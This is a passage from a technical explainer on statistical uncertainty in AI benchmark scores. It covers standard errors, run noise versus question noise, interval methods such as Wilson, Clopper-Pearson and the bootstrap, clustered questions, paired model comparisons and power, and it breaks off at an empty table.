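# Uncertainty and shrinkage in small-sample comparisons of AI models

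## What a benchmark score estimates

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks and a rule for marking the answers. AI developers run each new model on various benchmarks and publish the share of questions it gets right, usually beside the scores of its predecessor and competing models. Safety tests work similarly. For example, a tester might count how often a model refuses dangerous requests and report the percentage.

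Many benchmark test sets are small. On a set of 50 questions, each answer is worth two percentage points, so two or three lucky answers can put a model four or six points ahead of its predecessor. Some standard statistical methods measure the uncertainty in a score or in the difference between two scores. Others correct the score by shrinkage, which moves a noisy result toward a prior expectation or the average of related results, and moves it further when the data are weaker. All of these methods treat a benchmark score as an estimate of a true value that nobody observes directly.

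Chance affects a benchmark score in two ways. Question noise comes from the selection of questions. A benchmark includes only some of the many questions that would have served equally well, and another selection might have suited a given model better or worse. Run noise comes from the model itself. A language model normally picks each word of its answer at random from a set of weighted options, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists other causes of this variation, including hardware that does not compute in exactly the same way every time and randomness in the environment where an agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps, with tools) works.

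A score is therefore an average over sampled questions and sampled answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which noise comes only from the choice of questions. Model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52, and each model always gives the same answer to the same question. B is still not reliably ahead. If A has an even chance of knowing any question that might have been picked, its number of correct answers out of 100 has a standard deviation of 5, so a gap of two could easily come from the choice of questions.

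### Standard error and the population of questions

The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates, over repeated samples. For a proportion p of correct answers to n independent questions, with one answer to each:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A score of 50% on 50 questions has a standard error of √(0.25/50) = 0.071, or 7.1 percentage points. For a score of 90%, it is 4.2 points. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so a tester needs four times as many questions to halve it. With 200 questions, the standard error for a score of 50% is 3.5 points. The formula fails near 0% and 100%, where testers need other interval methods. For example, it gives a perfect score a standard error of zero regardless of the number of questions.

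The repeated samples in the definition must come from some population. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) assumes that the questions are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen super-population of possible questions. The value to estimate is the model's average score over this whole super-population, which Anthropic's plain-language companion piece, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), calls the "question universe".

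Benchmark authors do not draw their questions at random from a population. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) used the 100 most recent public problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, and they concede that treating these as a random sample is an idealisation. Other authors select questions deliberately. Terminal-Bench tests agents on software and other technical tasks in the command line, and according to its release note for version 4.0, the maintainers dropped two tasks because the latest models solved them in all five attempts. The super-population is then something like all the questions that the benchmark's authors would have written and kept, and the standard error covers only the chance variation in sampling from those questions. If those questions as a whole are unrepresentative of the work that users care about, the standard error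 does not include the resulting error.

The standard error also depends on whether the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several questions at once. When Miller allowed for this grouping in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

### The fixed set and the questions beyond it

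*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), report AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two true values that a score might estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those. The plain average of the marks can estimate either, but its uncertainty depends on which one is being estimated.

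A developer that claims only a score on 50 specific questions, and nothing about questions that nobody has written, could reasonably object to the idea of a super-population. Once the set is fixed, the score has no question noise. It still has run noise, because the same model might score a little differently on the same 50 questions tomorrow. Wang accepts this fixed-set reading where the questions themselves are the goal, as in a driving-knowledge test with a published list of questions, or an attempt on one particular open problem in mathematics.

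Benchmarks rarely have that role. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter of teaching material on AI measurement, says that people who report that a model answered 430 of 500 questions almost never care about those 500, and that they publish the number because they expect it to generalize. A developer who limits the claim to the fixed set can no longer conclude that the model would do better on a question outside it, let alone that it is better at mathematics or programming. An announcement that gives the small run-to-run margin and then speaks of improved ability has moved from a claim about the fixed set to a broader one. Which claim is tested can change the result of a comparison. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

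Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of mixing up the two readings. They ran 16 models five times each on 99 of their LeetCode problems (one was excluded because of missing responses). For the typical model, treating the 495 results as independent questions gave an error margin about half as wide as it should be for new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set.

### How much reruns can remove

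The two kinds of noise add up in a simple way if one works with variances, the squares of standard deviations. Call B the between-question part, the variance of the model's chance of success from one question to another. Call W the within-question part, the variance of its results on the same question, averaged over questions. With n questions and R runs of each:

standard error = √( (B + W/R) / n )

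When each mark is either right or wrong, B and W add up to p(1 − p), so with a single run this formula reduces to the earlier one. For a fixed set, B drops out and the standard error is √( W / (nR) ).

On a hypothetical test of 50 questions with B = 0.15 and W = 0.10, one run has a standard error of √(0.25/50), or 7.1 percentage points. Unlimited reruns would remove W's contribution and leave a standard error of √(0.15/50), or 5.5 points.

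| Runs per question | Standard error for new questions | Standard error for the fixed set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 points | 4.5 points |
| 2 | 6.3 points | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points | 2.0 points |
| Unlimited | 5.5 points | 0 |

Only more questions can reduce the remaining standard error of 5.5 points. Running 100 such questions once each gives a standard error of 5.0 points, which is lower than reruns of the original 50 can give, however many there are.

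How much of the variance comes from differences between questions, and how much from differences between attempts at the same question, depends on the test and the model and can't be determined from the score alone. NIST compares two groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The models scored about 83% on both. On word problems about small tables, they were fairly consistent on each question, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. On questions about the validity of logical arguments, they were less consistent from one attempt to the next.

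A tester has to rerun the questions to learn the split between W and B. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems by the research organisation Epoch AI, provides a small example. Its hardest part, Tier 4, had 48 problems at the time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's model GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs and eight in total. It solved four of those eight in only one run, so there was run noise even though the two scores were equal. This puts W at roughly 0.04 and B at roughly 0.07. The figures are rough because they come from only two runs, and because one run used OpenAI's web app and the other Epoch AI's own test software.

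Reruns would have helped only a little on LeetCode problems. Zhou and colleagues found that the average model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited reruns would have narrowed the error margin by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. The drop from 7.1 to 5.5 points in the invented test is near the top of that range. These results are for models run at a low temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is), and reruns may help more on other tests. In an example by Miller, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. B is then 1/12 and W is 1/6, so reruns could remove up to two thirds of the variance, and four runs per question remove half.

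Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to make the model give the same answer every time. In his true-or-false version of the example, the model then always gets a question right if it previously had a better than even chance, and always gets it wrong otherwise. W disappears, but B triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total is exactly what it was for a single run, and reruns can no longer reduce it. Wang observed such a shift when he compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Question noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and run noise at 0.8, with a similar total.

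### Why test sets stay small

Several prominent benchmarks have stayed small or shrunk, even though more questions would reduce the uncertainty in their scores. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school contest that developers use as a benchmark, has two papers a year with 15 problems each. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 338 problems for all of FrontierMath after a revision in June 2026, with 295 in Tiers 1 to 3, which leaves 43 in Tier 4. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, two of the 43 are public and the main scores are based on the private ones, so a single Tier 4 problem is worth about 2.4 points. *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a page by Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's sponsors, lists 89 tasks in version 2.1, 74 in version 3.0 and 66 in version 4.0 (August 2026). The same page lists 101 tasks for MBABench 2.0, where agents build financial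 models in spreadsheets, and 108 for OSWorld 2.0, where they operate a computer.

| Test set | Questions or tasks | Standard error at a score of 50%, one run |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 9.1 points |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 43 | 7.6 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6.2 points |
| MBABench 2.0 | 101 | 5.0 points |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 | 4.8 points |

Some tests are smaller still. In June 2026 Terminal-Bench (2026) released three "challenges", each of which is a benchmark with a single large task.

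Expert labour is one reason benchmarks are small. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the field several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so writing and checking them is slow. In its June revision, Epoch AI had to address errors in 42% of the problems, even though experts had vetted them. According to Terminal-Bench, domain experts examine the tasks for version 3.0 of its benchmark, and several kinds of agent attempt them, before the maintainers accept them. More than 100 contributors and reviewers worked on its 74 tasks.

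The tests are also expensive to run. In version 4.0, an agent has up to eight hours for each task, and Snorkel AI lists costs of about $100 to $9,600 to fully evaluate one model. Evaluating the leading entry, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, cost $4,700, or about $70 per task.

These prices bear on the choice between reruns and new questions. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs per question that gives the smallest standard error for a given budget:

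best number of runs = √( (W/B) × (cost of a new question / cost of one run) )

If a new question in the invented test costs as much as 100 runs, the best number of runs per question is about eight. Rerunning expensive questions is sensible up to a point, but it also leads testers to report only the uncertainty that reruns reveal. Snorkel AI gives Opus 5.5 a score of 64.8% ±3.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. It says the margin reflects run-to-run variance but doesn't say whether 3.1 is a standard error or a wider range. Either way, the margin applies only to the 66 fixed tasks. If the ratio of B to W were the same as in the invented test, and each task had five attempts (the number in Terminal-Bench's submission command for version 2.1), the standard error for new tasks of the same kind would be about 4.8 points. Wang says it is incorrect to base confidence intervals on run noise alone, and cites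 an earlier Terminal-Bench paper as an example.

Using very hard tasks does not generally make up for having few of them, even if no model can guess its way through them. When models solve some of the tasks and fail on others, the results vary by luck like any others. Wang grants one exception. If a model solved an important open problem, a sample of one would be enough, because everybody had put the chance of success near zero beforehand. But the tester should expect the model to fail on such a problem, and would learn little from the failure.

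This argument relies on a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true value before anyone has seen the new data. A tester who knows the older versions of a model might think that the new one's true accuracy is probably near 60%, and very unlikely to be below 45% or above 75%. Suppose the model then scores 72% on 50 questions. Combining the prior with this result gives the posterior, an updated distribution for the true value. Its centre falls between 60% and 72%, nearer to whichever is more precise, the prior or the score. With only 50 questions the prior matters a good deal, so the tester has to be able to defend it. After 5,000 questions the posterior would be centred almost exactly on the score.

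## Intervals for one model on a small test set

An interval shows how far the true accuracy could plausibly be from the score. The usual interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. On a small test set, this interval is often too narrow, especially when the model gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong.

### Confidence intervals and credible intervals

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given a prior and the data. Coverage is the share of a method's intervals that contain the true value across many simulated datasets. A 95% method with 80% coverage misses the true value four times as often as it should.

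Suppose a model answers 36 of 50 questions correctly, a score of 72%, and the tester reports a 95% confidence interval from 58% to 83%. The 95% is how often the method would produce an interval containing the true accuracy over many test sets. This particular interval either contains the true accuracy or doesn't, and giving a probability that it does requires a prior. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that people commonly misread a confidence interval as a credible interval, which here would mean a 95% chance that the true accuracy is between 58% and 83%.

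### The normal interval

The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in the title by Bowyer and colleagues). According to this theorem, the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. In about 95% of repeated samples, then, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, which means that the true accuracy is within 1.96 standard errors of the score. The exact standard error depends on the true accuracy, which nobody knows, so the method uses the observed score p instead:

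normal interval = p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

For 36 correct answers out of 50, this gives 59.6% to 84.4%. Statisticians also call it the Wald interval.

The method approximates the distribution of scores with a bell curve and uses the observed score to calculate the standard error. Both approximations are poor when n is small and p is near 0 or 1. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which would rule out any true accuracy below 100%. With 17, 18 or 19 correct out of 20, the upper limit is above 100%.

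Bowyer and colleagues found both faults when they computed normal intervals for a 20-question tool-use test by the software company LangChain and a 15-question paper of the AIME mathematics contest. Some of the intervals had zero width and others went outside the range from 0 to 100%. A normal interval can also have zero width on a larger test set. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in text written by language models, gives the example of a 100% failure rate on 180 prompts.

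### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, keeps the bell shape but not the other approximation. It goes through every possible true accuracy θ and keeps those for which the observed score would be within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error for that θ. In symbols, it keeps every θ for which

(p − θ)² ≤ z² θ(1 − θ) / n, with z = 1.96.

The solution of this quadratic inequality is

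Wilson interval = [ p + z²/(2n) ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

For a perfect score, p = 1 and the condition becomes 1 − θ ≤ z²θ/n, so θ must be at least n/(n + z²). For 20 out of 20, the interval runs from 20/23.84, or 83.9%, to 100%. For the 100% failure rate in *LatentMD*, the interval starts at 97.9%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal distribution. The binomial distribution gives the chance of each possible number of correct answers. If the model got k questions right, the lower limit is the accuracy at which the probability of k or more correct answers would be 2.5%. The upper limit is the accuracy at which the probability of k or fewer would be 2.5%. For 20 out of 20, the lower limit θ satisfies θ²⁰ = 0.025, so it is 83.2%. In general, the limits are quantiles of beta distributions, which describe quantities between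 0 and 1. Beta(a, b) has mean a/(a + b) and becomes more concentrated as a and b grow.

Clopper-Pearson lower limit = 2.5% quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1)

Clopper-Pearson upper limit = 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

With no correct answers the lower limit is 0, and with no wrong answers the upper limit is 1.

The third interval is a credible interval from what statisticians call the Beta-Bernoulli model. It starts from a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the test. Each correct answer adds one to the first parameter and each wrong answer adds one to the second:

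posterior = Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

The interval runs from the 2.5% quantile of this posterior to the 97.5% quantile. After 20 correct answers out of 20, the posterior is Beta(21, 1) and the interval is 83.9% to 99.9%. It excludes 100% because it leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. The narrowest range containing 95% of the probability is 86.7% to 100%.

| Method | 36 of 50 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
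|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 59.6% to 84.4% | 85.4% to 104.6% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 58.3% to 82.5% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 57.5% to 83.8% | 75.1% to 99.9% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Credible, uniform prior | 58.3% to 82.5% | 76.2% to 98.8% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

For 36 out of 50, the Wilson interval and the credible interval under a uniform prior agree to the first decimal place. A reader who mistakes this Wilson interval for a credible one therefore gets roughly the right numbers, if a uniform prior is reasonable. A more informative prior would give a different credible interval.

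### How a uniform prior shrinks the score

A uniform prior may look neutral, but it already moves the estimate. The mean of the posterior is (k + 1)/(n + 2), the score the model would have if the tester added one correct and one wrong answer to the results. It can also be written as a weighted average:

posterior mean = p × n/(n + 2) + 50% × 2/(n + 2)

This adjustment shrinks scores toward 50%, and the effect is stronger on smaller test sets. A score of 36 out of 50 moves from 72% to 71.2%, 20 out of 20 from 100% to 95.5%, and 3 out of 3 from 100% to 80%.

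The Wilson interval's midpoint is also pulled toward one half, even though its derivation involves no prior. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) writes the midpoint as a weighted average of the score and one half, with weights n/(n + z²) and z²/(n + z²). Since z² is about 4, the midpoint is roughly the score after adding two correct and two wrong answers. Anglin also describes Agresti and Coull's simpler method, which adds those four answers and then calculates an ordinary normal interval.

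Bowyer and colleagues describe the credible interval as a shrunken form of the Clopper-Pearson interval. The credible interval takes both limits from the beta posterior under a uniform prior. The Clopper-Pearson interval is wider because its lower limit comes from a beta distribution with one fewer correct answer than that posterior, and its upper limit from a beta distribution with one fewer wrong answer.

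### Testing the methods on simulated data

Researchers can measure coverage only when they know the true accuracy, so they use simulated data. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each one, they generated 200 sets of right and wrong answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), which makes 80,000 datasets. They then calculated an interval for each dataset with each method and counted how many of each method's intervals contained the true accuracy.

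At 100 questions, 95% normal intervals covered the true value only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse on smaller sets. Wilson intervals and uniform-prior credible intervals stayed close to 95% coverage at all four sizes, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

This comparison favours the credible interval because the simulation drew the true accuracies from the uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. Under that condition, a 95% credible interval is guaranteed to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with accuracies clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%, and with accuracies fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%. When the accuracies were clustered, the credible intervals tended to be too wide on small test sets, but this problem shrank quickly as the number of questions grew. The coverage of the credible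 intervals generally did not fall below that of the normal intervals.

An interval with good average coverage can still have poor coverage at particular accuracies. Suppose a model with a true accuracy of 98% is tested on 10 questions. If it gets one wrong, the uniform-prior interval ends at 97.7% and misses the true value. The interval contains the true value only when the model gets all ten right, which happens 82% of the time. The uniform prior suits this model badly because it gives as much weight to an accuracy of 10% as to one of 98%.

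### Why the bootstrap fails

Many evaluation tools calculate intervals with the bootstrap. The program draws n answers at random from the n observed ones, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the new set's score, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting scores as the interval. This version, called the percentile bootstrap, needs no formula, and testers can apply it to almost any measure.

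A small test set may not reveal failures that a larger one would. If all 15 answers are correct, every bootstrap resample also has 15 correct answers, so the interval has zero width.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, measured how often this matters while choosing the default methods for evalstats, a free software package for small AI evaluations. Arawjo ran synthetic tests with 12 true pass rates from 2% to 98%, and also drew small random samples from real benchmark results, using the score on the whole benchmark as the true value.

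| Coverage of 95% intervals | Synthetic, 15 questions | Synthetic, 100 questions | Real results, 15 questions | Real results, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.1% | 91.3% | 84.9% | 94.9% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 69.4% | 91.4% | 85.5% | 95.3% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 94.6% | 96.1% | 96.2% |

The synthetic figures are so low partly because seven of the 12 pass rates were at most 10% or at least 90%. A model with a true pass rate of 98% answers all 15 questions correctly about 74% of the time, and the resulting zero-width interval misses the true rate. The real benchmark results were less extreme, and the bootstrap had caught up on them by 100 questions.

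More elaborate versions of the bootstrap did not solve the problem. The four that Arawjo tried covered between 60% and 72% in the synthetic tests with 15 questions. Another common remedy replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t-distribution, which statisticians use for small samples. This raised the coverage of the normal interval only from 69% to 72%, because an interval with a standard error of zero has zero width whatever the multiplier. The Clopper-Pearson interval covered 98.6%, but it was about 10% wider than the Wilson interval on average over all the synthetic tests.

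Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 questions and recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores. Judging by the real results, that cut-off is cautious for a single score on a typical benchmark. But the tester doesn't know beforehand whether the true pass rate is near 0% or 100%, and the Wilson interval takes no extra work. Arawjo's package gives no statistics for fewer than 15 questions. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) is more permissive, proposing Wilson intervals for an agent's success rate even over three attempts at a task. Such an interval is valid but very wide. For example, three successes in three attempts give a range from 44% to 100%.

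Some testers need the bootstrap because their measure has no simple formula. Anglin proposes that they add one or two correct answers and the same number of wrong ones to the data before resampling, so that a perfect score no longer produces identical resamples. In Anglin's simulations, with 10 to 250 cases, this version was more accurate than the ordinary percentile bootstrap, which was among the worst methods, along with the normal interval.

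### Questions that come in clusters

All these intervals assume that the questions are independent. Many benchmarks, like DROP, violate this assumption because they contain clusters of questions that share a passage, template or software project.

Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information by the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of the score. For clusters of m questions each:

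design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the model always gets either all or none of a cluster's questions right. Suppose a test has 50 questions about 10 passages, five per passage, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 3, so the 50 questions give about as much information as 17 independent ones. At a score of 50%, the standard error rises from 7.1 to 12.2 points.

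A tester can estimate this effect from the results. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of questions in the same cluster:

clustered standard error = √( SE² + (1/n²) × sum over pairs of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ and sⱼ are the marks on two different questions in the same cluster, and s̄ is the average mark. The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. A pair adds a positive term when the model scores above average on both questions or below average on both. If results within clusters are unrelated, the positive and negative terms roughly cancel, so the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

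The size of the correction varies between benchmarks. The standard error tripled on DROP, but Miller found smaller increases on two other tests. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

### Too few clusters

These benchmarks have hundreds of clusters. The clustered standard error is unreliable when there are only a few, because it estimates the variation between clusters from the clusters in the test. Apart from a negligible difference, the formula adds up the deviations from the overall average within each cluster and squares each total. If there is only one cluster, the deviations add up to zero, so the standard error is zero. With two clusters of equal size, the formula gives on average half of the true variance.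 With ten, it gives about 90%, but the estimate is noisy, and a multiplier of 1.96 doesn't allow for that.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how related problems affect intervals, using real model results on GSM-Symbolic. This benchmark contains many versions of the same school mathematics problems, each made from a template. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and compared a small mathematics model's score on each set with its score on the whole pool. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 versions each. The ordinary normal interval had about the same width in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

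Qiu then tried a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole templates instead of single problems and is the bootstrap counterpart to the clustered standard error. With 10 templates its coverage was 85%, much better than 51% but still well short of 95%. It did worse on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark with 500 tasks from 12 software projects. For sets of 40 tasks, its coverage was 82% with four projects, 53% with two and 0% with one. The ordinary interval still covered 83% with one project. Tasks from the same project were only weakly correlated (ρ was about 0.04), and ignoring the clusters did less harm than estimating the variation between projects from just one project.

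The missing information has to come from outside the test set. Qiu estimated ρ from other data, such as earlier systems' published results on SWE-bench Verified, and widened the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For GSM-Symbolic, ρ was about 0.74, so with 10 versions per template the standard error grew by a factor of 2.77, from 3.4 to 9.4 points, close to the measured 9.2. Coverage on the sets with few sources rose to between 93% and 98%, and on SWE-bench it was 94% to 95% even with a single project. However, coverage was as low as 76% when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

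For clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own accuracy, scattered around the overall one. Another parameter, with its own prior, sets how widely the clusters scatter. In their simulations, only this method had the right coverage at every sample size, while the ordinary and clustered normal intervals both fell short on small sets. Later checks varied the overall accuracy but always drew the scatter from the distribution that the model assumed. The results therefore don't show how the method performs when real clusters differ more, or less, than its prior suggests. With one or two clusters, that prior would largely determine the width of the interval.

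### The case for the normal method

Miller recommends the normal method for evaluations in general. The central limit theorem applies when scores have finite variance and the number of questions is large, and many well-known benchmarks have thousands of questions. Miller sees no need for the bootstrap in ordinary cases, because a simple formula gives the standard error.

The choice of method hardly matters on large test sets. For 950 correct answers out of 1,000, the normal interval is 93.6% to 96.4% and the Wilson interval is 93.5% to 96.2%. The difference is small at moderate scores even on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that Miller uses as an example. With 137 problems solved, both limits of the Wilson interval are about 0.8 points lower. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal method is adequate for thousands of questions, but they decline to name a number below which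 it always fails, because that depends on the context. They argue that testers don't need such a number, because the alternatives are as easy to use, perform no worse on large sets and perform much better on small ones. The slowest of their Bayesian calculations took 200 milliseconds.

This argument is convincing for right-or-wrong answers to independent questions, each run once. The argument for Miller's method is stronger in more complicated cases, because the method extends easily to clusters, differences between two models, and marks between 0 and 1, such as partial credit or the average of several runs. The basic Wilson formula covers only right-or-wrong marks. If a tester runs 50 questions five times each, the results can't be entered into the Wilson formula as 250 independent answers, but the normal method can use the 50 averages.

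Small samples also cause problems for partial-credit marks between 0 and 1. In Arawjo's synthetic tests with 15 questions, the standard t-interval contained the true value 88% of the time. An interval calculated on a transformed scale, which stretches out the values near 0 and 1, contained it 95% of the time, so it is a better option for these marks, though a less familiar one. There is less evidence on intervals for repeated runs. Arawjo's package includes a version of the Wilson interval for them, but Arawjo leaves its validation to future work.

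How the questions are grouped can matter far more than the choice between these formulas. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 questions, the normal approximation reduced coverage from 95% to 92.5%. In Qiu's tests on 100 problems from 10 templates, treating the problems as independent reduced coverage to 51%. A Wilson interval would not have fixed that, because it also assumes independence.

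## Comparing two models on the same questions

A claim that one model beats another depends on the difference between their scores, which has its own standard error. Suppose a developer runs an old model and a new model once each on the same 50 questions. The old model gets 30 right (60%) and the new one gets 36 right (72%), a gain of 12 points.

| | Old model right | Old model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
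| New model right | 27 | 9 | 36 |
| New model wrong | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Both models are right on 27 questions and neither is right on 11, so those 38 questions don't contribute to the difference in their scores. The whole gain comes from the 12 discordant questions, where only one model is right. The new model is right on nine of them and the old model on three.

### The paired difference

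Mark each question +1 if only the new model is right, −1 if only the old model is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these 50 marks is the paired difference, (9 − 3)/50 = 0.12, which equals the gap between the two scores. If b questions favour the new model and c favour the old one, then

variance of the marks = (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²

paired standard error = √( variance of the marks / n )

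Here the variance is 0.24 − 0.0144 = 0.2256, so the standard error is √(0.2256/50) = 0.067, or 6.7 points. The normal 95% interval is 12 ± 13.2, or about −1 to 25 points. The results are consistent with the new model being no better than the old one, or better by twice the reported gain.

An outsider who sees only the two published scores can't do this calculation, because it needs the results for each question. The outsider has to treat the scores as if they came from two separate sets of questions:

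unpaired standard error = √( SE_new² + SE_old² )

The two scores have standard errors of 6.35 and 6.93 points, which combine to 9.4 points. The interval then runs from about −6 to 30 points.

The paired interval is narrower because the two models tend to find the same questions easy or hard. If the test happens to contain many easy questions, both scores rise and the difference between them changes little. In terms of variances,

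variance of the difference = variance_new + variance_old − 2 × covariance

The covariance measures how much the two models tend to succeed on the same questions. If their successes were unrelated, both would be right on 0.72 × 0.60 = 43% of the questions. They are both right on 54%, which gives a covariance of 0.108 and a correlation of 0.49. Pairing therefore removes about half the variance, and an unpaired comparison would need about 98 questions for the same precision. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it requires no extra questions, and recommends that developers publish the correlation along with the paired difference and its standard error.

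Pairing cancels only the noise that the models share. Each model has separate run noise, which stays in the difference between their scores. Even two runs of the same model disagree on an average fraction 2W of the questions, where W is the within-question variance. With W = 0.10, as in the earlier invented test, that is about ten of 50 questions. The 12 discordant questions in the example are therefore weak evidence that the two models have different strengths, and many of them could change on a second run.

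### Why overlapping error bars mislead

Many charts show each model's score with its own error bar, and readers check whether the bars overlap. In the example, the normal intervals overlap, at 46% to 74% for the old model and 60% to 84% for the new one. Arawjo notes that this check doesn't determine which model is better.

Two such intervals do not overlap only when the gap is larger than 1.96 times the sum of the two standard errors, which here is 1.96 × (6.35 + 6.93) = 26 points. The paired interval excludes zero when the gap is larger than 1.96 × 6.7 = 13 points. The overlap check therefore requires a gap twice as large as necessary.

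Checking whether the error bars overlap also ignores how often the two models differ on the same question. If the scores are still 30 and 36, but the new model solves everything the old one solved and six more questions, the error bars are the same as before and overlap just as much. But only six questions are now discordant, all in the new model's favour, so the paired standard error falls to 4.6 points and the interval for the difference runs from 3 to 21 points.

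*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, nevertheless recommends a version of the overlap check. Under its rule, two models count as performing differently if their credible intervals don't overlap. If the intervals overlap partly, the result is inconclusive, and if one lies entirely inside the other, the models count as equivalent.

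Concluding that two models differ only when their separate intervals don't overlap is safe, but it would miss many smaller differences. The standard error of a difference can never exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors, so if two normal intervals don't overlap, the paired interval also excludes zero. The rule was sufficient in one example, where the intervals on 1,000 coding questions were 34% to 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 47% to 53% for GPT-4o.

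The rule for equivalence is harder to defend. Suppose the 12 discordant questions had split six to six. Both models would score 66% with identical intervals, so they would count as equivalent under the rule, even though the paired interval would still run from −14 to 14 points. To claim equivalence, a tester should decide in advance how small a difference is negligible, then check that the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin. A Bayesian analysis can produce this interval directly by subtracting one model's accuracy from the other's in each posterior draw. The analysis must also include the question-by-question agreement between the models. The statistical model that Luettgau and colleagues fit in this example uses only the number of correct answers on each test.

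### Power and the minimum detectable effect

An interval describes a result the tester already has. Before running a test, it is more useful to know the test's power, which is the probability that it detects a true difference of a given size. "Detects" here means that the result is statistically significant at the 5% level, which for a normal interval means the 95% interval excludes zero.

For that to happen, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Observed differences scatter around the true one. If the true difference is exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all samples fall short and the power is 50%. For 80% power, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. This gives the minimum detectable effect:

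minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

With a standard error of 6.7 points, this threshold is about 19 points. A test of 50 questions on which two models disagree this often can therefore reliably detect only very large gains. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about long videos, cautions that smaller effects can still be detected. In the example, the test would detect a true gain of 13 points about half the time.

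Turned round, the formula gives the number of questions needed for a true gain δ, if a share d of the questions is discordant:

questions needed = 2.8² × (d − δ²) / δ²

For a true gain of 3 points and the same 24% of discordant questions, this is 7.84 × 0.2391/0.0009, or about 2,080 questions.

| True gain | Power with 50 questions | Questions needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
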